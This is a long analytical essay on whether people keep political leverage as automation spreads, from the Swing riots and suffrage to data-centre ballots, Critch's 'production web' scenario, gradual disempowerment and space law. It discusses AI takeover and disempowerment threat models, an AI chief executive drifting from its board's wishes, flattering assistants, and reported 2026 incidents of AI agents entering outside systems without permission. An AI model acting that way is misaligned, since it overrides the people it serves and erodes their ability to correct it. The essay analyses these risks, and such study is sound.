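Even so, many farmers did not replace the broken machines. Hobsbawm and George Rudé considered this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Caprettini and Voth wrote in the abstract of their 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots. They left this claim out of the 2020 article, so it deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots.

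The labourers lost in court but succeeded on the farms, where the risk of arson could outweigh a machine's savings. Suppose a machine saved a farmer £20 a year, but owning it raised his risk of a £500 arson loss by 5 percentage points. That added £25 to his expected losses, so he did better to hire men with flails. Rioters could influence him because he could go back to using labourers. The owner of a fully automated battery plant has no workforce to go back to, so she might respond to a threat to the machines by buying better security.

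Full automation doesn't make machines harder to damage. An automated battery plant still depends on power lines and roads, and it has no night shift to notice an intruder. Protesters might also be more willing to attack a building with nobody inside. The biggest change would be in the response, if cameras and robots could find and stop attackers without waiting for the police.

### Why elites extended the vote

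The best-known explanation of how ordinary people got the vote centres on the fear that such riots would grow into a revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites were trying to prevent a revolution when they gave power to people who would use it to tax them, and that a promise of money would not have been enough.

The promise was hard to believe because people can't threaten a revolt all the time. They need a crisis, such as a bad harvest or a lost war, to bring them out together, and once they have gone home the elite can stop paying. The vote was a more credible offer because voters could keep demanding money after the crisis.

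Suppose, for example, with invented numbers, that a revolt would be worth 30 to the poor over ten years, and that the elite can afford to pay them 10 in a crisis year but will pay nothing in other years. If there is a crisis now and later ones come one year in ten on average, the poor can expect 10 now and an average of 1 a year for the next nine years. That totals 19, so they gain more by revolting. If they get the vote and use it to obtain 4 a year, they receive 40 over the ten years and do not revolt.

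If a crisis came every second year, the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could keep its monopoly on power, because the poor would expect 10 now and 5 a year afterwards, 55 in total, and would have no reason to revolt. The model thus implies, surprisingly, that a frequent threat can lead to regular handouts and a rare one to democracy.

This example would hold even if the elite needed no workers, as long as the poor could still overthrow it and take its property. Automation might make revolt more attractive, because a captured factory could keep running without its former managers if its software obeyed the new owners. Automated policing matters more to the pessimistic argument than automated work does, because if police robots made revolt permanently impossible, the elite in the example would not have to offer anything.

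If everyone expected those robots to arrive next year, the poor could get 10 now and nothing afterwards, so a single payment would not satisfy them. They would have good reason to demand something permanent, such as the vote, while they could still threaten a revolt. But an elite that later controlled the robots could take the vote away, so even the vote would be a weaker promise than it was in the nineteenth century.

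The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, using data on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbours, and found strong support for the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But a revolution in a neighbouring country can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and this method cannot easily separate the two effects.

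Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars led governments to extend the vote. One plausible reason is that governments needed men to fight, a need that would disappear with automated armies.

Britain's experience after the Swing riots fits the theory only partly. Aidt and Franck studied the 1832 Reform Act, which gave the vote to more middle-class men. In an early version of their paper, they found that violence affected the result of the 1831 election, which reformers needed to win, but that demonstrations, meetings and petitions, rather than violence, influenced how MPs voted on the bill itself. The farm labourers who had rioted mostly had to wait until 1884 for the vote.

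Fear of revolution also does not explain women's suffrage well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long campaign of petitions, and nobody seriously expected a revolution by women. So rulers sometimes share power for other reasons, such as persuasion or competition between parties. Automation does not obviously remove those reasons.

### Soldiers who would not fire

Whether a revolt succeeds has often depended on whether soldiers will fire on the crowd, and automated policing would remove that check. In April 1812, a soldier guarding a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire refused to shoot at the Luddites attacking it, and a court martial sentenced him to 300 lashes. His refusal did not change the outcome, because the other defenders fired and the attack failed. In Petrograd in 1917, large numbers of soldiers mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated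 within days.

Officials can refuse too. During the Swing riots, magistrates around North Walsham in Norfolk publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, then told magistrates not to make such concessions to the rioters.

This power depends on how many people are needed to carry out an order. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the order. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that they all obey is less than 1%. If it needs only five people to direct a force of robots, the chance is 77%. This calculation assumes that refusals are independent, which they rarely are, since one soldier's example can encourage others and officers can choose units they trust. But the ruler's position still improves as the number of people needed falls.

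Software could also refuse orders. In the published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that people trying to seize power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and says it wants Claude to refuse to help, as those others could. If such training worked, automated forces might be harder to misuse than human ones, because every copy of the model would refuse the same order. But a government could train its own model to obey, or remove the refusal from someone else's, and every copy of that model would then follow its orders.

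### Pensioners

If the pessimistic argument is right, people who neither work nor threaten anyone should get very little. Pensioners are a good test, because they have no work to withhold and rarely riot. Yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of output on public pensions. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889, largely to draw workers away from socialism. Fear of socialism may therefore explain how pensions began, but it hardly explains why democracies have kept paying them for so long. A more likely reason is that pensioners vote in large numbers.

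Votes can win concessions that strikes have failed to win, as happened in France over the pension age. In 2023 French unions held months of strikes and marches against raising it from 62 to 64, but the government pushed the change through. In October 2025 a prime minister who needed the Socialists' support to survive in parliament agreed to suspend it.

Pensioners also have the support of their working children, who would otherwise have to provide for them, and of most other workers, who expect to draw a pension themselves one day. They can also say that they paid for their pensions. If nobody worked, the support from working children and the claim to have paid would both weaken. But nearly everyone would then depend on the state as pensioners do now, so politicians who wanted to cut the payments would face opposition from most of the electorate.

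### Voting against data centres

Campaigns against data centres in the United States come closer to what voters might do about automated industry. Few of the campaigners work in the buildings they oppose. They object to noise, pollution, water use and higher electricity bills, and they press local officials who can refuse permission.

Several organisations count the data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, but their figures are not directly comparable. Data Center Watch, a research group that sells detailed reports on the subject, found in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. For April to June, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion and 843 opposition groups, with at least one group in every state except Hawaii, according to Tom's Hardware's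 *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026).

The latest count, by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, covers July to September. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives an estimate of $64 billion for the investment involved. Relae's count is lower than Data Center Watch's partly because it excludes projects that were only delayed, so the lower number doesn't show that opposition is weakening.

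On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Some reports exaggerated what these votes did. The measures were local, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts only about six places that specifically banned construction, though its headline describes all ten states as voting to ban data centres. Many other places cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

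More than half of the measures began with citizens instead of elected officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to overstate the gap, but even a much smaller one would suggest that spending more was not enough to win. An opinion article in the Straits Times, *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, points out that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or restrict data centres.

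These voters have at most slowed construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which relies on satellite images, found that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second. Construction picked up again in October. Another 58 gigawatts were under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

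As with the Texas pause, the new limits mostly affect projects that have not started construction. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review expects operating sites to become more valuable because they will face less new competition. Companies that already have data centres may therefore profit from local campaigns against new ones.

The next test will be at state level. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, and those states account for 41% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States.

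Full automation would leave this kind of leverage mostly intact, since residents used their votes and their local officials' power over land. It might even help residents, because the owner of a factory with no local employees to vote in its favour would have to win over the town with tax payments or cheap electricity.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone also came through lawmakers, so it did not depend on a strike. It would apply to a shop like the one Luna manages, where a human has to take real responsibility for a dismissal. But the law protects only people who have jobs. A fully automated firm has no employees to fire, so it would comply without changing anything, whereas a limit on its water use would still affect it.

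### When the loser stays in office

Votes have an effect only if someone carries out the result. In December 2016, President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election, conceded and then changed his mind. Troops from other West African countries crossed the border in January. The Gambian army chief said his soldiers would not fight them, and Jammeh left the country.

In Myanmar the army rejected the result of the 2020 election and seized power in February 2021. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff stopped work in protest, and the strikes crippled hospitals and banks. But most soldiers continued to obey, and the generals kept control of the government. The country badly needed the strikers' labour, but that was not enough to protect the election. In the Gambia the soldiers would not fight for the election's loser, so nobody had to halt the economy.

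This suggests that citizens have more to lose from automated armies than from automated factories. If robots had guarded Jammeh's residence, the outcome might have depended on whether their software still accepted his orders after the election. A parliament could require such robots to stop obeying a president whose term has ended, but engineers outside the president's control would have to check the software before the vote.

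## Whether governments could stop an automated economy they depend on

A government with electoral support and loyal soldiers can still hesitate to restrain companies that run its country's power stations and grow its food. This problem is central to Andrew Critch's production web scenario, in which a group of automated companies needs nothing from outside the group.

### Three versions of one story

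Critch published the idea on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several versions of much the same story. In the first, technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that automate less fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Within a few years they replace nearly all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

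The firms sell people many cheap goods. Because banks are too slow, the firms switch to digital currencies that leave regulators no paper trail. Nobody can make a case against them in court, because cases under competition law depend mainly on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms' aims threaten them, the factories are well defended and supply too many basic needs to be closed. The firms then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

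In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks and regulators adapt. Some banks automate so that payments still pass through them, and governments demand regular reports on what each firm spends and how society benefits. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. When some people ask for a shutdown, officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

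The stories end the same way because competition to produce more drives all of them, no matter who takes each step. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would achieve little if another took its place.

As an argument about governments, the stories have five premises:

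1. Competition drives people out of firms, because firms that keep them are slower.
2. Automated firms deal with one another faster than auditors can follow.
3. People come to depend on what these firms produce.
4. Stopping the firms then costs more than a government can bear.
5. Governments that restrain the firms earlier lose ground to governments that don't.

If all this is true, a government can act early and fall behind, or act late and find that it can't afford to.

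### Automated firms that still serve their owners

People may well leave firms, but this does much less harm if the firms keep working for their owners. In the comments under the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would be just as automated, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently. He asked at what point such a firm would start using its resources against its owners. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI manager should work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

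Critch answered with a story about a company board and its AI chief executive. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip more of them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will suit the members less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal. Critch added that tiny imperfections can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

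Christiano replied that an AI that keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of a misaligned system. He seems right, and the multiplication is valid only if nobody corrects any of the errors. But Critch's story requires only that boards accept a slightly less faithful manager in return for speed. Christiano expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that passed their audits, so he did not trust commercial incentives to produce safe ones.

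They also disagreed about whether firms that pursue only growth would crowd out the rest. Christiano imagined an average saver who reinvests 99% of income and another who reinvests 95%. He estimated that the second saver's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of a saver's wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by about 31%, and the second saver ends up roughly 6,900 times richer than before. The effect is weak for that amount of growth, though an economy that doubled every year would grow that much in just over 13 years.

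Critch thinks ruthless firms would also gain ground because people who care about human life but want more influence would find it easiest to invest in such firms or copy them. Christiano asked why ruthless firms would be better at gaining influence, and why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate at the expense of their own countries. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Their human owners would welcome that deal too, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

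### Auditing at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall in an important futures market stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds and buyers came back. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. Officials couldn't have investigated quickly enough to help, but a limit set in advance could take effect as quickly as the traders acted.

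Auditors also don't need to read everything. Suppose automated firms make a million deals a day and one in a thousand is illegal. Auditors who check 1,000 deals at random each day have a 63% chance of finding an illegal one on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. The same checks would work just as well if the firms made a billion deals a day, because the odds depend on how many deals the auditors check, not on the fraction they check.

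The calculation assumes that auditors can see every deal and recognise which ones are illegal. Governments can also automate much of this work, although an auditing AI might share the blind spots of the AI it inspects. Secret deals are a harder problem. In the first production web story, regulators lose track of the firms once payments leave the banks.

A government could respond by barring its courts from enforcing unreported deals. Automated firms can exchange money through escrow software without a judge, but software can't evict a tenant who stops paying or make a supplier hand over 1,000 tonnes of steel. The firms could do these things themselves only by force, which would make them much more conspicuous. They would still need an electricity grid, whose operator could ask for the reports before connecting them.

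### How much a shutdown would cost

Suppose automated firms produce 1% of a country's output and double their production every year, while everyone else's stays the same.

| Year | Automated output | All other output | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 | 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 91% |

At this speed, if parliament begins to worry in year five and takes a normal two years to pass a law, automated firms will produce most of the country's output before the law applies.

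An economy can get most of its output from automated firms without depending on them, though. If the government in the table stopped every automated firm in year ten, output would fall by 91% to 99, almost what it was at the start. The shutdown would be a disaster only if the old farms and power stations had closed because they couldn't match the automated firms' prices. Governments could pay to keep some of them open, much as they pay to store oil and grain for emergencies.

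The skills of people who no longer do the work are harder to preserve. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a chain in which governments delegate to AI because people are less efficient, people then lose their abilities, and resistance becomes less and less possible. Such skills proved valuable in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A fully automated grid might have no manual switches, or nobody who knew how to use them.

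Governments have sometimes chosen not to prosecute companies for fear of damaging the economy. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder money. The US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if the bank paid $1.9 billion and improved its controls. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could hurt the economy.

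In 2020, however, governments closed large parts of their economies to slow the spread of Covid-19. British output fell by about a fifth in April alone. This suggests that governments can accept large economic losses when voters see people dying, particularly if food shops and power stations stay open. Governments would find it harder to act against the firms in the production web, which do their damage slowly while shops remain well stocked.

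Even heavy dependence might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that would need five painful years to rebuild its own farms is in serious trouble, but its people are not permanently disempowered by this definition.

### Taking a firm over without switching it off

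Real governments have many options between tolerating firms and fighting them, though the officials in the third story see none. A government can refuse a firm a licence to expand, fine it, or split it up. On 1 January 1984 the American telephone company AT&T gave up its local services, which became seven regional companies, and people could still make calls. But the breakup came more than nine years after the government sued, and an industry that doubled every year would have grown about 500-fold in that time.

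Governments can move faster when a bank fails. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and a federal agency took charge of it. Customers could get at their money on Monday morning. Germany did something similar on a larger scale in 2022, when the gas importer Uniper was close to collapse after Russia cut supplies. The state took control by buying about 99% of the company, because Germany couldn't do without the gas.

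The law can limit a government's power to take over firms. In 1952 President Truman seized US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A government that expects to need this power quickly would have to pass a law granting it beforehand.

In each of these takeovers, staff continued to do their jobs under new management. An automated firm has no staff to resign in protest, so nationalising one could be easier than nationalising a bank, if its software can be controlled by the new owner. If it can't, the government owns the firm legally but doesn't control it, and has to cut the power or send soldiers. Testing this while the firm is still small would be a sensible precaution. Regulators could require every essential automated firm to hand control to a state administrator for one day a year.

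Nationalisation has an obvious drawback, since a government that owned all the automated firms would need its citizens' taxes and labour even less.

If the software doesn't carry out government orders, the government can still use its army. The factories in the production web are too well defended for force to work, but most states don't let companies have armies, so a firm would have to arm itself secretly or get permission. Britain once allowed the East India Company to have an army, which had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament nevertheless tightened its control of the company over several decades, and the Crown took over its territories and troops in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India.

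The company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where Parliament had power over them, and many of its officers had families and property there. A fully automated firm might have no people a government could pressure in this way, which is a good reason never to let one have weapons.

### Whether leaders would see it coming

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, argued in the same comment thread that political leaders would not let the production web get that far. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that an unregulated automated economy was going to kill everybody, including the leaders themselves.

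Shulman thinks the powerful governments involved are few enough to reach an agreement. They could also make large sacrifices for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals, so they would have much less reason to worry about losing ground. Within each country, honest AI systems could help officials detect and suppress a company that tried to overthrow the government. He makes an exception for a case where AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone can stop them.

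Critch doubted that the danger would be obvious enough to bring leaders together. He imagined two countries whose cultures both favor protecting human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence too slowly and subtly to alarm anyone. The group's automated companies make the country stronger, and the rival country lets a similar group grow to keep up. By the time the leaders feel threatened, they have little power over either group. Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

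Another commenter suggested that leaders might trust military AI that performed well in other areas but was bad at avoiding war. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advice, although he thought they probably wouldn't.

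The disagreement is partly about whether the danger would be more like nuclear war or climate change. Governments have avoided nuclear war for decades because leaders know that it could kill them within hours. They have done much worse on climate change, where the harm comes slowly and each country gains by leaving emissions cuts to others. Shulman expects the danger from an automated economy to resemble that of nuclear war. In the production web stories, it is closer to climate change until very near the end, so his argument depends heavily on advisers who can convince politicians of a danger that voters can't yet see.

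### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control even if factories were undefended. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of a longer paper, argues that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives the basic reason: the economy, the state and culture serve people largely because people are useful to them.

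Companies and states depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and this dependence gives strikes and mutinies their force. Culture also depends on people, though this argument is less familiar. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruin their followers tend to die out. If AI produces most films, news and conversation, an idea could spread widely without benefiting any human.

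A loss in one area can cause losses in the others. Suppose most people lose their wages. Automated firms then supply most tax revenue and political donations, and the state relaxes its rules on them. AI-made news presents the change as progress, so fewer voters object when the firms ask for more. After this repeats a few times, the people who might have reversed the first step have less money, fewer allies in government and perhaps less desire to try.

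*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that these forces would probably leave a few people with extreme power, whereas the original paper predicts that humanity as a whole would lose power. Wages may disappear, but income from machines goes to their owners, who are human by default. Even if AIs earned good wages, people could tax them at more than 50%. Viewers with money would still choose what to watch, and people tend to copy those who are visibly doing well.

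The reply is most persuasive about leaders, because only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most important countries. If they had truthful AI, it would warn them before they lost power, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The author guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what its users want is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

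Political constraint is in one sense more likely to survive if a small group could still stop the firms. But if that group is only a few dozen people, everyone else has to hope that they use their power well.

Jan Kulveit replied that the people at the top of a state often serve the institution more than they control it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has almost no say over the money. AI that served "the government" might likewise leave ministers to approve whatever it proposed. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since the English beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. That correction is fair, but it also weakens the case for relying on foresight, because Charles I saw what Parliament wanted to take from him and still lost the war he fought to keep it.

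Leaders might also give up power knowingly. One of the paper's authors suggested that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if AI took everything afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up in the short term.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a version of the danger that its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs, and firms gain an advantage from AI that is slightly unfaithful but doesn't seek power. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The weak point is that the AI would have to stay slightly unfaithful for years while millions of very capable AI systems worked on making it more faithful, and they might succeed.

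### Opposition along the way

A slow loss of power gives people time to resist it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in which feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He considers this implausible given the history of technology, and expects campaigns, counter-campaigns and differences between countries to redirect the process or reverse parts of it.

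Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are a mild example of people acting early. A shutdown does the least damage while the old economy is still there, so a government has far better choices if voters become frightened at 7% automation in the table above than at 56%.

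Opposition works only if institutions respond to it. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory depends on today's institutions serving people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they have overestimated how well institutions do this, reforms that rely on the same institutions may fail too. Jedlička's criticism has a similar gap, because angry campaigns can push a government towards reckless competition as well as caution.

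### How companies and governments responded in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The responses of companies and governments were a small test of whether they would slow down a valuable industry.

AI companies have paused some of their work themselves. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to the Wall Street Journal.

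These pauses are evidence against the simplest view of competition, that it prevents any firm from ever stopping. They are weak evidence about longer delays, because most lasted only weeks and left existing products on sale. The companies also chose when to stop and kept the right to decide when to start again.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. An auditor who found a serious problem would have to rely on the company or on public pressure to fix it. The incoming Democratic Congress could try to turn these promises into law.

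The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has more power over the companies. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI industry. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the most serious incident, so the disclosure probably didn't prompt it. An investigation lets officials legally require companies to hand over documents and can lead to a lawsuit or a binding settlement, but opening one doesn't restrict any model.

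The European Union went further in law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A firm that expected its sales to double within a year might pay that and carry on, but losing the European market would be much harder to accept.

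The American response is better evidence of the government's willingness to intervene than of its ability to do so. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and the Texas grid pause had both come quickly, without a new law or an automated auditor. After the incidents, the administration could have asked Congress for binding rules but chose a voluntary agreement.

None of this shows whether a government could overrule an automated firm that refused to obey. All the companies involved had human executives who could go to prison and employees who could switch off the computers, and nobody yet depended on their newest models for food or electricity. A harder test would be a European order to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks used every day, especially if the company warned that nothing could replace it.

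## Automated mining and manufacturing in space

A European order to withdraw an AI model has force because the company behind the model has customers and bank accounts in Europe. Nobody governs the Moon or the asteroids, but existing law makes states answer for what their companies do in space, which gives them a reason to keep control of fully automated firms that mine and manufacture there. That law was written for objects launched from Earth, and it fits much less well if machines on the Moon build other machines out of lunar soil.

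### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has more than 115 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II bans national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, so no state has land on the Moon to register. A firm there would face no land tax or zoning, but it couldn't ask a court to confirm that it owned its site.

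Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company needs authorisation from the "appropriate" state, which must then supervise it for as long as it operates. The treaty doesn't define the appropriate state. It could be the country where the company was formed or the one it operates from, and these may differ. Supervision can also be limited in practice. US agencies license launches, re-entries and radio signals, but as of 2025 none had clear authority over a mine or factory once it was on the Moon.

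Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launched it, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. If the United States has registered a mining robot on the Moon, a US court can order the robot's owner to shut it down.

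### Two standards of liability

The 1972 Liability Convention adds detail to Article VII. According to UNOOSA, the UN's space office, it makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft, but liable for damage in space only if the state was at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million without having to prove carelessness, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

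This convention protects people on the ground better than the Delaware draft does, since the draft can leave victims unpaid once an AIC's capital runs out. If an AIC's satellite falls on a foreign town, that town's government can claim the full cost of the damage from the launching state. States therefore have good reason to demand insurance before a launch, as the United States does. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* notes, however, that claims go through diplomatic channels and that the convention does not cover the launching state's own nationals.

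Fault is harder to establish if AI makes the decisions. Suppose an American mining robot drives into a Japanese one on the Moon. Japan has to show that the fault lies with the United States or with "persons" for whom it is responsible, and an AI manager is not a person. Japan could argue that US officials failed to supervise the company operating the robot. If no official could have foreseen the AI's mistake, Japan may get no compensation.

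A company might also move its legal home after a launch. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an entry in a legal encyclopedia, notes that the treaty doesn't explicitly link responsibility under Article VI to liability under Article VII. If the American company moved to Luxembourg, Luxembourg might have to supervise the robot while the United States remained liable as the launching state. That would give US officials a strong reason to object, which they don't have when a company moves its legal home from Delaware to Nevada.

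### Owning what a machine digs up

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does not mention ice that has already been extracted. A 2015 US law entitles American citizens to own, use and sell the resources they obtain in space, subject to US international obligations. It counts any entity formed under federal or state law as a citizen. Read literally, that includes an ownerless LLC of the kind Bayern describes.

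Luxembourg's 2017 law also lets companies own space resources, but a licensed operator must have at least two people in charge and disclose its main shareholders. A fully automated firm could not meet those terms, so it would probably choose the United States. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles under which extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation. More than 60 countries have now signed.

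Supporters of private mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the water. The main treaty opposing this view is the Moon Agreement of 1979, which declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its members promise to set up an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries are parties to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

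Even the Moon Agreement may allow mining. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a submission by Space Renaissance International, which campaigns for space settlement, argues that the agreement bans ownership only of resources "in place", so a company could own them after removing them. The Islamic Republic of Iran (2026) argued at the UN that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation covers private entities and individuals as well as states.

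Comparing space mining to fishing is reasonable for a few tonnes of ice, but the comparison gets weaker as a mine grows. The sea is open to others once a fishing boat leaves, whereas a factory that covers the ground keeps everyone else off it, even if its owner claims to own only the metal.

A UN working group is trying to settle some of this. A July 2025 paper by its chair and vice-chair, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), separates the provisions with broad support from the disputed ones. States broadly supported the ban on appropriation and a duty to authorise private mining in advance and supervise it continuously. They disagreed about whether to declare that extraction is not inherently appropriation, and about whether a state could set up a temporary safety zone around a site. A firm that can't own a site could use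 such a zone to keep rivals away.

According to Space Renaissance International, negotiators provisionally added wording on extraction to the main text that September. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* lists further versions from October and December 2025. In April 2026 the chair promised a consolidated draft by early September and said the group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The working group's mandate is only to recommend principles, so agreement would not by itself create binding law.

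### A machine that nobody launched

Suppose an American company launches a factory to the Moon from French Guiana, and the United States registers it. The factory builds a second factory out of lunar soil, and the second factory builds a tanker to carry water to Earth orbit. The tanker breaks up, and a piece destroys a house in Perth.

The 1975 Registration Convention requires a launching state to register objects it launches into Earth orbit or beyond. Nobody launched the second factory, so no state is clearly required to register it. Jurisdiction under Article VIII also applies only to launched, registered objects. But the article's sentence on ownership, reprinted in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, includes objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body". The company therefore has a good claim to own the second factory, though the drafters may well have been thinking of a base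 assembled from launched parts.

Supervision is the easiest question, because Article VI applies to activities, regardless of who built the machines. As long as an American company runs both factories, the United States has to supervise both. The answer becomes unclear if the company no longer exists. For example, if it consisted of two LLCs that owned each other and a court dissolved them, the machines could keep working with no obvious government to supervise them.

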